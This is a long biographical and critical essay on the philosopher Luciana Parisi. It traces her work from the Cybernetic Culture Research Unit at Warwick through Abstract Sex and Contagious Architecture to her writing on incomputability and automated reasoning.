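# Luciana Parisi: career and work from Warwick to Goldsmiths and Duke

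## Doctoral work at Warwick and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, to 1999

Luciana Parisi is a philosopher of technology and Professor of Literature at Duke University. She received her doctorate from the University of Warwick in 1999 and taught in London until 2019. Her books include *Abstract Sex* (2004), on biotechnology, and *Contagious Architecture* (2013), on algorithms in design, and she has since turned to artificial intelligence and automated reasoning. Her Duke faculty profile, *Luciana Parisi*, lists her as a member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) during her student years. The CCRU was a collective of students and academics that began at Warwick in 1995.

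### Warwick in the mid-1990s

Warwick had Britain's largest graduate school in philosophy outside Oxford, and most of its students came to study Continental philosophy, the modern German and French tradition. In 1995 three of the university's postgraduates staged the second Virtual Futures conference there. Durham (1995), reporting for *Times Higher Education*, counted 540 people, nearly twice the previous year's attendance. They had come for philosophy papers, techno music and a performance artist who let electric shocks move his left arm. Eric Cassidy, one of the organisers, told Durham that the department's factions were Platonists, followers of Jacques Derrida and a newer group, the "cybernetic materialists", which he estimated at "Nick Land, Sadie Plant and 70 per cent of the graduate school". Land lectured in the department, and Plant was about to join from Birmingham.

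Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and its central idea is feedback. Negative feedback damps a change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room, while positive feedback amplifies one, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, favoured negative feedback. In "Cyberpositive", an essay first presented in 1992, Plant and Land instead welcomed runaway processes, above all the tendency of markets to break up structures of control. Parisi has since used the term more broadly. In *What Is (Machine) Philosophy?*, a 2021 interview credited jointly to Parisi and Morgan, she defines cybernetics as a "historical reconfiguration of metaphysics on behalf of technics", meaning a change, in technology's favour, in what philosophers take reality to be.

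The group's other main source was the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who wrote *Anti-Oedipus* and *A Thousand Plateaus* together. Deterritorialisation is their term for something coming loose from the place, use or code that held it, as custom does when a market turns common land into something for sale. Strata are the layers in which matter and social life settle and harden. At the 1995 conference, the writer Manuel DeLanda gave what Durham thought was the only convincing account of their most obscure term, the "body without organs". He described it as a raw flow of energy, such as lava, that drives the processes from which form emerges. The CCRU also treated it as something to aim at, and one member, Anna Greenspan, called it "an ethical injunction".

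Plant brought cyberfeminism to this mixture. She and the Australian art collective VNS Matrix had independently coined the word in 1991. In *Revisiting the Future*, the artist Cornelia Sollfrank (2016) describes it as a feminism for the twenty-first century that drew its enthusiasm from digital networks nobody had yet properly explored. Plant's *Zeros + Ones* (1997) became the best-known British book of cyberfeminism.

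The group's style of writing is called theory-fiction. It mixes philosophy with fiction and is meant to act on its readers as well as describe the world. Mark Fisher, a member who later became a well-known cultural critic, described it in *Why K?* (2005), a post on his blog k-punk, as theory done through popular culture instead of theory about it. In *Renegade Academia* (1999), the music journalist Simon Reynolds recounts a demonstration in which members sat him between three cassette players to hear their reconstruction of a conference paper. One looped a string of words like a spell, another played a prose poem in a deadpan American voice, and the third played insect-like clicks that turned out to be human speech with the vowels removed.

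### The unit and the university

Plant was about to leave academia when Warwick offered her a research fellowship and the prospect of her own research centre. She accepted and brought many of her Birmingham students with her. The CCRU dated its beginning to October 1995. In the first year its members ran reading groups, a seminar on Afro-Futures and a journal, *Collapse*, and they organised the third Virtual Futures conference by themselves.

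Friction with the Philosophy Department followed in the second year. According to Reynolds, Warwick had expected something close to Internet studies. The students instead wanted to include neurology, thermodynamics and jungle (fast, bass-heavy dance music of the period) in their doctoral theses. Fisher asked "who would mark it?!", and Plant herself admitted that finding external examiners for such work was a practical problem.

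Plant resigned in March 1997. Land, her main ally and former partner, took over as director, and the university decided to wind the unit down after one more year. Andrew Benjamin, the department's Director of Graduate Studies, told Reynolds that a proposed research centre at Warwick had to pass through several committees and acquire an external body to oversee its standards, and that Plant left before any of this was complete. "Officially, you would then have to say that CCRU didn't ever exist", he concluded, though he granted that students held seminars in an office some fifty metres from his own with CCRU on the door. The members embraced the ruling. Their communiqué of November 1997 states that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist". Reynolds (1998) prints it at the head of a shorter version of his article, in *Simon’s interview with CCRU (1998)*.

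Benjamin called the story "pedestrian" and denied any conspiracy. His account explains why the unit had no formal standing on the day Plant left, but it explains less well why nobody completed the paperwork under Land. Benjamin admitted to "mixed feelings" about what Plant and Land did. The department also did not treat Land's publications as philosophy when it assessed its research output, and Land felt obliged to resign his lectureship. Fisher said the department's strategy was to wait for the unit to die rather than to kill it, which seems about right.

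By then the group was already moving out. It held its Virotechnics conference in Wolverhampton, 35 miles away, in October 1997, and when Reynolds visited, the members were working from a top-floor office above a Body Shop in Leamington Spa. Land was leading them towards numerology and the occult. Their material included charts combining the Kabbalah with H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a "Professor Barker" whom Land was reluctant to call imaginary. Plant told Reynolds that she could not go along with the number mysticism.

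### Williamson's objection

The CCRU's opponents on the left objected more to its economics than to its numerology. Land's essay "Meltdown" presents capital as a process that uses up human beings and to which man is "a problem, drag". Fisher, later one of capitalism's better-known critics, told Reynolds that "Nothing ever died of contradictions!", meaning that Marxists were wrong to expect capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions. Plant had supported the miners' strike of the mid-1980s but had come to think that cultures, like species, flourish for a while and die out.

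Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history at Middlesex University who had publicly argued with the group more than once, called all this "inevitabilism". She said that talking about capital as a flow lets the speaker avoid moral judgement, even though most of those flows do serious harm. She thought it also ignored human agency, contrary to the evidence of history. She said that "human will is not nothing" and that people have performed huge acts of courage and altruism. Another complaint was that the group took ideas from chaos and complexity theory, which describe physical processes, and applied them to society as metaphors while insisting that they were not metaphors.

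Reynolds counters the point about agency with a passage from Plant's *Zeros + Ones*. Plant writes that nothing takes the credit or the blame for runaway tendencies or for the attempts to regulate them. She says political struggles matter, but cultures are too complex for anyone to attribute their changes to the people who tried to bring them about. This is a reasonable account of causes, and more moderate than "Meltdown", but it hardly addresses Williamson's moral point. Plant rules out blame as well as credit, yet a person can fail to steer an economy and still be answerable for cheering it on.

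Steve Goodman, a member who later became Parisi's co-author and who makes music as Kode9, responded to Williamson's objection about metaphor. He told Reynolds, "Our analysis is materialist, rather than ideological", and said that parallels run through every scale, from the geological to the cultural. This restates the claim Williamson was disputing. To answer her, he would have needed to show, in a particular case, that a market and an ocean current obey the same dynamics, but he offers no such case in the feature.

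Parisi continued to side with the group in this argument. In *Luciana Parisi Interview* (2004), she told the media theorist Matthew Fuller that the human species is not the agent of capitalism, that agency "is not entirely anthropomorphic", and that capital is neither good nor evil in itself. She also raised a question from Deleuze and Guattari that is missing from Plant's passage: why do people desire their own enslavement? That question brings human motives back into the account, if not human will in Williamson's sense.

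### Parisi in the group

It is unclear how large a part Parisi played in the CCRU. Reynolds does not mention her in either version of his article. He found three women and four men in the Leamington office, and the women he connects with the unit in its later phase are Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston and Jessica Edwards, a former rave dancer who had just joined. So Parisi was probably not among those who spoke for the CCRU to a visiting journalist, and may well not have been in the room. Her absence from the article shows little more than that, because the group made impersonality a principle and published some of its texts under the collective name, which makes individual contributions hard to trace.

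Fisher, an insider, counted her as part of the unit, calling her and Goodman "Ccru agents" in the 2005 post. According to *Luciana Parisi*, a biography from about 2006 by the German arts organisation thealit, she worked extensively alongside the unit on what cybernetics contributes to an understanding of media culture.

The CCRU published its journal *Abstract Culture* in "swarms", bundles of five short monographs. A reprint, CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), lists the contents of the first three swarms. Parisi signed one piece, "Amphibious Maidens", with Livingston and Greenspan, in the third swarm (Winter 1998).

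"Amphibious Maidens" follows the menstrual cycle, with headings such as "The Day of Blood" and "The Day of the Egg". Its two heroines are the Hindu goddess Kali and Lilith, in legend Adam's first wife, who refused to lie beneath him. The paper recasts Kali's third eye as two glands in the brain, the pineal and the pituitary. In the dark, the pineal gland releases melatonin, which holds back the reproductive hormones; in the light, the pituitary gland speeds them up. The three authors read this loop as a control system that does not always serve reproduction. In their account, the egg need not wait for sperm or follow the rules of meiosis, the cell division that prepares eggs and sperm for sexual reproduction. They look instead to mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and copy themselves without sex. They also argue that a body carries earlier stages of evolution within it and that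 the move to dry land "is not an irreversible process", in contrast to the usual story of a straight line from bacteria through fish and reptiles to mammals.

Much of this fails as biology. The piece treats an anatomy textbook as no more authoritative than Lovecraft or the nineteenth-century occultist Helena Blavatsky, and it relies on Ernst Haeckel's theory that an embryo replays the evolution of its ancestors, which biologists abandoned long ago. A defender would reply that theory-fiction does not aim at biological accuracy. But then Williamson's complaint about metaphor applies with some force, because the piece uses hormones to give its argument a credibility that the goddesses could not. The piece does establish that some of Parisi's later themes were in place by 1998: sex apart from reproduction, bacteria, and a feminism that starts with cells before turning to social roles. Three people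 signed it, so nobody can tell which of these themes she contributed.

"Amphibious Maidens" also bears on the CCRU's reputation. Peter Heft, who edited the reprint, contrasts a description of the later unit as a "Cthulhu-style boys' club", after Lovecraft's monster, with the recollection of Nicholas Blincoe, who completed a Warwick PhD in 1993, that the group felt "much more feminist and queer" than people now suppose. "Amphibious Maidens" supports Blincoe. It came out after Plant had left and while Land was the dominant figure, so the feminist strand continued after its founder's departure.

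Parisi gave her own account of those years at the end of the 2004 interview. Fuller had asked whether a theorist's prose could behave like the processes it describes, and suggested a link with her "occasional parallel work" with the CCRU. Parisi replied that the unit's writings and events had always been more than that to her, and were "intrinsically part of the production of Abstract Sex". She considered all writing collective, and said the encounter with the CCRU had started "a collective brain". The group thought of words as living bodies that spread like viruses and have unplanned effects, so that each concept is also an intervention in the social world. Her example was a short story she had written the previous year. Its editor wrote back at once to ask whether the events in it had happened, were about to happen or were invented, and she found these the most exciting questions anyone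 had asked about her writing in ages.

This testimony warrants some caution because Parisi was discussing a new book with a sympathetic interviewer. Fuller had moved in the same circles in the 1990s and had reprinted "Cyberpositive" in an anthology. But Parisi was claiming less credit for herself, and the overlap between the book's themes and "Amphibious Maidens" supports her account.

### The doctorate

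Parisi received her PhD from Warwick in 1999, according to Duke University. Neither Duke nor the thealit biography gives her thesis title, department or supervisor. Her department may have been Philosophy, where her co-author Livingston submitted her own thesis, *Touch-Sensitive* (Livingston 1998), in December 1998. This is uncertain, because the CCRU had its postal address in the Faculty of Social Studies and its students worked across departments on principle.

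Livingston's case shows the kind of objection a thesis of this sort could meet. One member of the Philosophy Department challenged her research by asking, "what's neurology got to do with capitalism?" A degree did not guarantee a post afterwards, either. In 2005, writing as k-punk from a further education college, Fisher complained that universities had shut out or sidelined everyone connected with the CCRU and many others who had been at Warwick. He named Goodman and Parisi as two people who had found academic positions "against the odds".

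## The University of East London, the move to Goldsmiths and Abstract Sex, 1999 to 2009

Parisi took a post at the University of East London, though it is unclear when she started. When Continuum published *Abstract Sex* in May 2004, it described her as Senior Lecturer in Digital Media Cultures in the university's Department of Cultural Studies. In May 2000 she had published an essay with Tiziana Terranova, a theorist of digital culture. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Terranova was a lecturer in the same department from 1997 to 2000, so the two may have been colleagues.

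Parisi and Terranova's *Heat-Death* (2000) is about genetic engineering and artificial life, the attempt to reproduce living processes in computer programs. In physics, heat death is a state in which energy is spread so evenly that nothing more can happen. The essay's subtitle pairs "emergence", in which living systems produce forms that nobody planned, with "control", industry's attempt to steer them. Parisi developed both ideas in *Abstract Sex*.

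### Sex without reproduction

*Abstract Sex* takes up a feminist dispute about cybersex and cloning. One side thought these technologies served an old male wish to escape the body, while the other thought they freed women's desire from motherhood. The philosopher Stella Sandford reviewed the book for *Radical Philosophy* in *Let's Talk about Sex* (2004), and her account of its argument is much easier to follow than the original. According to Sandford, Parisi thinks both sides assume that a body comes with a fixed set of possibilities, which technology can only abolish or extend. Parisi avoids this assumption by defining sex much more broadly.

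She took the definition from the American biologist Lynn Margulis. For Margulis, sex is the mixing of genes from different sources in one organism, while reproduction is the making of another organism. Humans combine the two, but bacteria can do them separately. A bacterium reproduces without sex when it splits into two copies, and it has sex without reproducing when it takes in a small ring of DNA from its neighbour, which leaves the number of bacteria unchanged.

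Gender is also a separate matter. The biologist and feminist scholar Deboleena Roy gives an example in *Bacterial Lives* (2018). When two bacteria join and one passes DNA to the other, textbooks call the donor "male" because it carries a gene sequence known as the fertility factor. But the donor can pass on the fertility factor too, which makes the "female" recipient "male". Margulis thought that bacteria first traded genes to repair DNA damaged by the sun, before the Earth had an ozone layer.

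Some bacteria went further and merged. In a 1967 paper, Margulis argued that mitochondria were once free-living bacteria. An oxygen-using bacterium got inside a larger cell, perhaps as prey or as a parasite, and neither destroyed the other. The host provided shelter and nutrients, and the bacterium provided energy. Over many generations, most of the bacterium's genes moved to the host's DNA or disappeared, until neither could live without the other. Biologists call this process endosymbiosis. Mitochondria still have their own small ring of DNA and still multiply by dividing in two, as bacteria do. Biologists now accept Margulis's account of mitochondria and of chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants, but most reject her similar account of the whip-like tails on some cells.

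For Parisi, this history makes human mating one late form of sex among many. She also argues that older forms continue within it, because an egg carries bacterial genes outside its nucleus and these recombine too. Her claim about recombination is too strong for mitochondria, which a child inherits almost entirely from its mother and whose genes pass down with hardly any mixing. By Margulis's definition, the ancient merger that produced mitochondria was sex, but their inheritance is mostly reproduction without sex.

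Parisi told Fuller that she had spent time in Margulis's laboratory, where she met "the parallel world of bacteria", and had joined study groups with geologists, oceanographers and molecular biologists who worked on endosymbiosis from different angles. Mark McMenamin, for instance, used fossils to develop his Hypersea hypothesis, on which life on land carries a kind of sea within it. There were also small expeditions into the woods and nights of stargazing with astronomers. The literature on scientists had led her to expect people intent on revealing nature's secrets, but she found a group that shared a minority hypothesis and enjoyed its daring. The experience changed her method. Her training had taught her to treat scientific truths as products of language and power, and she said she had to "twist the critical head" she had inherited before she could take the biologists' work seriously.

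Her admiration for daring has a drawback, because a theory's unpopularity does not show whether evidence will later support it. In the same interview she applied the term "nomadic science" to both symbiogenesis, Margulis's theory that mergers between organisms drive evolution, and the aquatic ape theory, which holds that human ancestors went through a phase of living in water. Researchers came to accept the bacterial origin of mitochondria because evidence for it accumulated. The aquatic ape theory has gained no comparable support.

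### From cells to capital

Parisi follows sex through three levels, which she calls strata, in Deleuze and Guattari's sense of the term. Each level continues inside the next rather than being replaced by it, much as bacteria continue inside the human cell.

The first level, the biophysical, is the cellular history described above. Parisi sets it against Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, in which mating exists to pass on the fittest genes. Sandford thinks this somewhat misrepresents current mainstream evolutionary theory, but she finds it useful as a contrast.

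Parisi argues that, at the biocultural level, industrial society imposes the pattern of human mating on desire and on the economy. Her main example is Sigmund Freud, who described desire as a pressure that builds up and discharges, like steam in an engine. She finds a related pattern in Karl Marx's account of how capital reproduces itself. She contrasts both with parthenogenesis, in which an egg develops without fertilisation. By this point she takes little more than vocabulary from biology, using the word for a desire that renews itself and needs neither a father nor a climax. Her model is Deleuze's analysis of masochism, in which waiting and suspense replace satisfaction.

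Parisi returns to biology at the biodigital level, which covers cloning and genetic engineering. Under Margulis's distinction between sex and reproduction, cloning is reproduction without sex, and moving a gene from one species to another is sex without reproduction. Roy points out that almost all molecular biotechnology depends on methods of gene transfer that scientists borrowed from bacteria. Parisi concludes that the industry has put a very old kind of sex to commercial use. In her account, capital used to keep unpredictable change in check and now profits from it.

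Fuller noticed that Parisi used the word "engineering" both for matter organising itself and for companies trying to control matter. She replied that companies' engineering never fully escapes matter's self-organisation, because no design can settle everything a product will do once it is among other things. Antibiotic resistance is a literal example, which she used the following year with Steve Goodman, her fellow CCRU member. In *The Affect of Nanoterror*, Parisi and Goodman (2005) explain that the genes for resistance often sit on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria share. By filling the environment with drugs meant to stop bacteria, medicine and industry created conditions in which resistance spread from one colony to another.

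Her political conclusions were less orthodox. She told Fuller that she appreciated Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri's *Empire* but rejected its division between capital and life. Hardt and Negri describe a global capitalist order that lives off the "multitude", the mass of people whose cooperation creates wealth, and argue that the multitude's vitality exceeds capital and could become independent of it. Calling capital a parasite on life assumes that parasites are separate from life, and endosymbiosis suggests otherwise. Parisi described capital and life as host and guest, each living off the other and both changing as a result. She therefore preferred "lines of flight", Deleuze and Guattari's term for ways out of an established order, to resistance, which she said would only strengthen its target.

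The mitochondrion is an awkward precedent for an endosymbiotic relation between people and capital, because it survived by losing most of its genes and its ability to live independently. If the comparison holds, we have to ask whether people or capital is losing its independence in the same way. Hardt and Negri, who write of parasites instead, at least keep that question in view.

Fuller also asked whether movements that directly confront the companies and states turning biological processes into commodities could be one useful pattern among the many she described. Parisi agreed that he had raised a real problem, but declined to treat it as a contest between two sides. She said that companies contain inventive processes as well as repressive ones, and that a movement can develop a small-scale fascism of its own. Both observations are fair, but they offer little practical guidance to someone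 campaigning against a gene patent. Parisi proposed cultivating "joyful passions", which for the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza are those that increase a body's power to act, and building new collective ways of living from them.

### Can bacteria settle anything about gender?

Reviewers disagreed about the book, but the split was not between science and the humanities. Goffey, reviewing it in *Mute*, said it developed a "productive critique" of human-centred theories of sex and gender, and called it a useful reminder of how small a place human sex has among living things. The sociologist Myra Hird, writing in *Feminist Studies* in 2009, appreciated its "vigorous and unapologetic engagement with scientific theories and evidence". Hird was hardly neutral, as she had written that she would rather be a bacterium than a goddess or a cyborg. Roy, who trained in microbiology and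 molecular biology, was "absolutely thrilled" by the way Parisi joined feminism to virology. She guessed that her old virology professor would approve of Parisi's account of viruses attacking bacteria but would not care about the link to feminism.

As the imagined professor points out, even if Parisi is right about the bacteria, she still needs to argue for what follows about people.

Sandford sympathised with the book's aim, because a theory that requires every body to be male or female cannot account for an intersex child. She also thought feminist philosophy needed better concepts of difference, and credited Parisi with showing why. But she called the book "a hellish read" and accused Parisi of repeating Deleuze and Guattari uncritically and of misreading Judith Butler, the philosopher best known for the idea that gender is performative.

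Sandford mainly criticised Parisi's monism, the doctrine, taken from Spinoza, that everything is a modification of a single substance. If cells, desires and economies are all of one kind, a concept from one can be applied freely to the others. Her example was "real subsumption", Marx's term for the way capital remakes the process of production itself. The term describes a change in a social relation, and Sandford argued that it makes no sense when applied to a molecular process such as symbiosis. She thought Parisi used it to mean little more than capital making fuller use of something.

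Sandford then compared Parisi with Randy Thornhill, who had proposed that rape is an evolutionary adaptation. She wrote that his interpretation of insect behaviour leads directly to claims about men and women. Parisi's politics are nothing like Thornhill's, but if it is wrong to derive human norms from insects, it is also wrong to derive them from bacteria, even when those norms are more congenial.

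Parisi's interview with Fuller took place in the same weeks as the review appeared. She did not mention Sandford in it, but her answers suggest a reply. She denied that nature is a fixed source of rules, describing it as "a process under construction" in which culture takes part. She also held that the link between sex and copulation had been crucial to how people define gender, so a change in the biological definition already disturbs the cultural one. Finally, she said that each composition of forces is "extremely specific and will never resemble another". This last point matters most, because it means that her monism need not make everything the same.

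The reply works well enough as a defence against people who appeal to nature. Anyone who says that biology ties sex to reproduction, or requires two sexes, has to explain away most of the history of life. It is harder to build a positive programme on the reply. If human arrangements are specific, an account of gender has to deal with wages, law and childcare, and studying gene exchange among bacteria does not show how to change any of those. Williamson had made much the same complaint about the CCRU's use of physics. Parisi had learned far more biology since "Amphibious Maidens", but the step from nature to society was still the weakest part of the argument.

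### Goldsmiths, fear and rhythm

Parisi moved to Goldsmiths, University of London, in about 2005. According to a biography hosted by the Center for the Humanities, she ran the MA in Interactive Media at Goldsmiths' Centre for Cultural Studies. She took over an existing degree, for which her co-author Terranova had been external examiner from 2002 to 2004. Parisi also supervised doctoral students. In a thesis on recording and time, Schuppli (2009) thanks her two supervisors, Parisi and Eyal Weizman, for the philosophical and political questions behind the work.

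Her essay with Goodman on terror appeared in a special issue on biopolitics, the politics of managing life. The contents list in *Culture Machine 2005* (2005) names Goffey, one of her kinder reviewers, as one of the issue's three editors.

Parisi and Goodman describe fear as "the future lurking in the present". They begin with the physiologist Walter Cannon, who tried in 1942 to explain reports of people dying after a sorcerer cursed them. Cannon proposed that terror prepares the body to fight or run. If the person does neither and the terror continues, blood pressure can fall far enough to damage the heart. Everyone around the victim must also treat the curse as real. Parisi and Goodman see something similar in the terror alerts after the September 2001 attacks. An alert about no specific danger keeps people anxious without giving them anything to do. The two suggest that this stress may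 weaken the immune system and leave the population less ready for a biological attack. They cite an article in *Vaccination News*, which is weak evidence for a claim about whole populations.

The essay's more durable argument is that a newer form of control acts on the future directly and helps produce the emergencies it is supposed to prevent. In older forms, a government tries to deter an unwanted event, or rehearses it in simulations and prepares. Parisi and Goodman look for the same change in medicine. Bacteria release signalling molecules, and when enough build up, the whole colony changes its behaviour, for example by becoming virulent. The biologist Bonnie Bassler and others were working on drugs that would block these signals instead of killing the cells. Parisi and Goodman then turn to "nanoterror", the prospect of engineers redesigning bacterial life atom by atom. In 2005 that was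 speculation, and the research on signalling gave it only modest support.

Parisi and Goodman went on to write about memory and rhythm. According to the arts wiki Monoskop, Parisi wrote articles on how digital media rewire memory and perception in the context of branding and marketing. This subject is close to the fear essay's, since advertisers also try to shape what people will feel before they feel it. "Extensive Continuum: Towards a Rhythmic Anarchitecture", which the pair wrote together, followed in December 2008. Its title borrows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's term for the web of relations that any possible thing must fit into. In 2005 they had quoted Whitehead on the human body as a "complex amplifier", taking him to mean that vibrations too small to notice can grow into feelings that a crowd shares. By March 2009 Parisi was applying the language of symbiosis to digital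 design in a solo article, "Symbiotic Architecture".

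## Goldsmiths, Contagious Architecture and the turn to automated reasoning, 2009 to 2019

Parisi stayed at Goldsmiths for another ten years, while her subject moved from living cells to algorithms. Duke University lists her final Goldsmiths titles for the whole of 2005 to 2019: Reader in Cultural Theory, head of doctoral studies at the Centre for Cultural Studies, and joint director of the Digital Culture Unit. But she was still a Senior Lecturer in spring 2013, according to her publisher's author note, which Rizomatika's *Luciana Parisi Contagious Architecture* (2013) reproduces. When she spoke at the University of Pennsylvania in November 2016, the university's biography of her listed all three later titles. She therefore probably became a Reader, the British rank just below professor, between those dates.

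The Digital Culture Unit was a research group within the Centre for Cultural Studies. Matthew Fuller, who had interviewed Parisi in 2004, also belonged to it. Few traces of its programme from her time survive, but *Book Launch* (2013), from the London gallery The Showroom, records one event that the unit organised with the gallery and the magazine *Mute*. Parisi discussed her new book there on 8 November 2013 with Howard Caygill, Eleni Ikoniadou and Alisa Andrasek. Goldsmiths' research catalogue dates the Centre from 1998 to 2017. By April 2019 Parisi was chairing the PhD programme in the Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies, according to a biography from Berlin's Haus der Kulturen der Welt, so Goldsmiths seems to have moved the Centre's work there. The unit outlived the Centre, and Goldsmiths' *Digital Culture Unit People* still lists Fuller as a member and Parisi's earlier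 co-author Tiziana Terranova as a visiting researcher.

While she was a Reader, Parisi was also a visiting professor in the Department of Rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Karlsruhe arts centre ZKM. This was probably around February 2018, since the notes for a lecture she gave in New York that month mention a visiting post. She left for Duke in 2019.

### Smooth buildings

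Parisi came to algorithms through architecture. In parametric design, an architect sets relations between quantities instead of drawing a fixed shape. The height of a roof might depend on its span, and the size of a window on the sunlight it receives. When one value changes, the software recalculates the rest and adjusts the whole design.

In 2012 Parisi, Terranova and the sociologist Celia Lury edited *Topologies of Culture*, an issue of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies what stays the same when an object is stretched or bent without tearing. The editors argued that culture was becoming topological, as lists, rankings and models put unlike things on a common scale and make continuous change seem normal. Parisi's article in the issue, "Digital Design and Topological Control", connected the smooth surfaces of digital architecture to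 a form of power that absorbs disturbances by adjusting to them. The article extended her argument with Steve Goodman that newer forms of control act on the future directly.

She looked for an alternative in Whitehead's mereotopology, his theory of how parts, wholes and boundaries fit together. Whitehead's world consists of separate events, each of which takes up what came before and adds something to it. Unlike a smooth surface, it can therefore have breaks, which Parisi considered the source of anything new.

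### Soft thought

Parisi developed the idea of soft thought with Stamatia Portanova, a theorist of dance and digital technology. In *Soft thought (in architecture and choreography)*, Parisi and Portanova (2011) define it as the "numerical and logical mode of thinking" that belongs to software itself. They argued against critics who valued code for its glitches and others who valued it for the sensations it produced in human bodies. In their view, both groups ignored that software mainly processes quantities.

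Parisi and Portanova relied on Whitehead's term "prehension" to call this processing thought. One thing prehends another when it registers it and takes it into itself, as a stone does with the water it falls into. A physical prehension takes in something that exists, while a conceptual prehension takes in a possibility, such as a number or a pattern, which Whitehead called an "eternal object". Neither kind requires consciousness. Parisi and Portanova concluded that an algorithm handling data has both, a physical prehension in the hardware and a conceptual one in its grasp of numbers as possibilities.

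Parisi and Portanova's position differs from two well-known theories of mind. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that thinking can extend beyond the skull into notebooks and computers. They agree that thought is not confined to the body, but object that Clark makes the machine an extension of a human mind. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson hold that cognition arises from a living body's interaction with its surroundings, which leaves out the computer.

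Their architectural example is *I've Heard About*, a 2005–06 proposal by the French studio R&Sie(n) for an unbuilt city. A robot would build it by secreting a cement-like material, using a program that responds to structural limits, natural light and chemical traces from the inhabitants. Each addition would change the data for the next, so nobody would draw the finished city. Parisi and Portanova say that such a machine thinks beyond its instructions. But a program that responds to new data is still following instructions, including any for revising its own rules. The project is good evidence that a designer can give up control of a form, but weaker evidence that the robot has taken over the thinking.

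The dance example is more convincing. The choreographer William Forsythe and Ohio State University built a website based on his piece *One Flat Thing, reproduced*. They mapped the dancers' cues and moments of alignment, turned them into algorithms and used the results for other purposes, such as guiding a machine that carved solid objects. The dance's counterpoint could therefore reappear as a graphic or an object with no dancer present. This supports the claim that a pattern exists apart from any one body, although Forsythe had defined what counted as a cue.

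### Chaitin's Omega

In *Contagious Architecture* (2013), Parisi extended soft thought into a general theory of computation. She argues that algorithms are a mode of thought in their own right and involve quantities beyond human cognition and control. Her main mathematical source is Gregory Chaitin, who introduced the number Omega in the 1970s.

Imagine feeding a computer a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. It is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt:

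Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), for every halting program p

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1.

Suppose a toy machine has only two halting programs, 10 and 110. The coin produces the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/8, so the machine's Omega is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. The sum is easy because the machine's description lists every program that halts.

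A general-purpose computer has no such list, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. We can run all the programs side by side and add each one's share when it stops, and the total rises towards Omega. But a program that has run for a million years may still stop tomorrow, so we never know how close the total is.

No cleverer method can exist either. Someone who knew that the toy's Omega began 0.011 could wait until 10 and 110 had halted, then conclude that no other program of three bits or fewer would ever halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and make the total too large. In the same way, the first n digits of the real Omega would be enough to determine whether each program up to n bits long halts. An algorithm that produced all the digits would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Chaitin also proved that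 the digits have no exploitable pattern, because any program that prints the first n of them must be roughly n bits long.

Omega is thus well defined but incomputable. Parisi takes this to mean that computation contains something its own rules cannot control. Webb (2026), in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, quotes her conclusion that "Randomness has become the condition of programming culture". Parisi also draws the political consequence that a government or company that relies on algorithms has to work with indeterminate probabilities and with what she calls "alien rules", which come out of the data.

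### Does incomputability make algorithms think?

Some of Parisi's mathematics is wrong. She and Portanova describe Omega as "a discrete infinity of real numbers", but it is a single real number for any given machine. In a later article she infers from Chaitin that outputs are "always bigger than inputs". This is false, because a program that counts the words in a novel outputs only a number. A program can print something longer than itself, but in Chaitin's theory the output cannot contain much more information than the program and its input together.

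The main inference fails even when these mistakes are corrected. A problem is incomputable if no algorithm solves every case of it, but this does not imply that an incomputable quantity plays a part in the algorithms people actually run. A program that sorts names alphabetically halts on every list, and Omega has no role in how it works.

Turing's result partly supports Parisi's argument. There is no general shortcut for finding out what a program will do, and sometimes we have to run it. Even a programmer who wrote every line can be surprised by the output, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks computers can only return what their makers already knew. But surprising output doesn't show that a computer thinks, since the weather is also surprising and few people would say that it thinks.

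Webb, who is sympathetic to Parisi, quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway's 2021 remark that incomputability is defined more by computation's limits "than by a positive set of capacities". Galloway also repeated M. Beatrice Fazi's quip that computer science is a field "defined by what it cannot do". Webb presents both remarks as support for Parisi, but Galloway's point counts against her, because her argument depends on the incomputable contributing something to thought.

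Fazi had also written the essay "Do Algorithms Have Fun?" (2014) with Parisi. They used "fun" in Whitehead's sense of enjoyment, meaning a process's satisfaction in completing itself. They argued that computation could have this kind of fun even if no human programmer or player enjoyed it.

Parisi and Portanova had in effect answered Galloway ten years earlier, when they wrote that the failure of calculation at its limit is "a symptom of the real presence of random quantities". In Whitehead's view, ideas are real and enter into every event, so Omega can be present in a sorting program without affecting the result. The drawback of this reply is that they also accept his view that every actual entity has a mental side, "no matter how small and how inorganic", so algorithms think only in a sense that applies to almost everything.

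Parisi sometimes makes a weaker claim. In a passage from *Contagious Architecture* that Webb quotes, she says that soft thought is not "a new cognitive function". That leaves the claim that software has its own ways of ordering data, which we misunderstand if we treat them as a poor copy of human reasoning. This weaker claim seems right, but it does not depend on Omega.

### From design to reasoning

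After the book, Parisi turned from design to reasoning. In "Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable" (2015), she argued that it was "no longer sufficient" to complain that computation reduces human thought to mechanical operations. In "Automated Thinking and the Limits of Reason" (2016), she objected to philosophers who refuse outright to describe what algorithms do as thinking. She thought a changing form of automated reasoning was emerging, and that critics who ruled it out in advance could not study it.

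Machine learning was a better example for her argument than Omega had been. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules and the computer applies them to data. In supervised machine learning, the computer receives data and the desired results, and searches for a rule that connects them. In *Critical Computation*, Parisi (2019) calls this "the automation of automation", because the machine produces rules as well as following them. She presented a version of the article at Durham University in February 2015, so it predates much of the machine learning that readers in 2019 would have had in mind.

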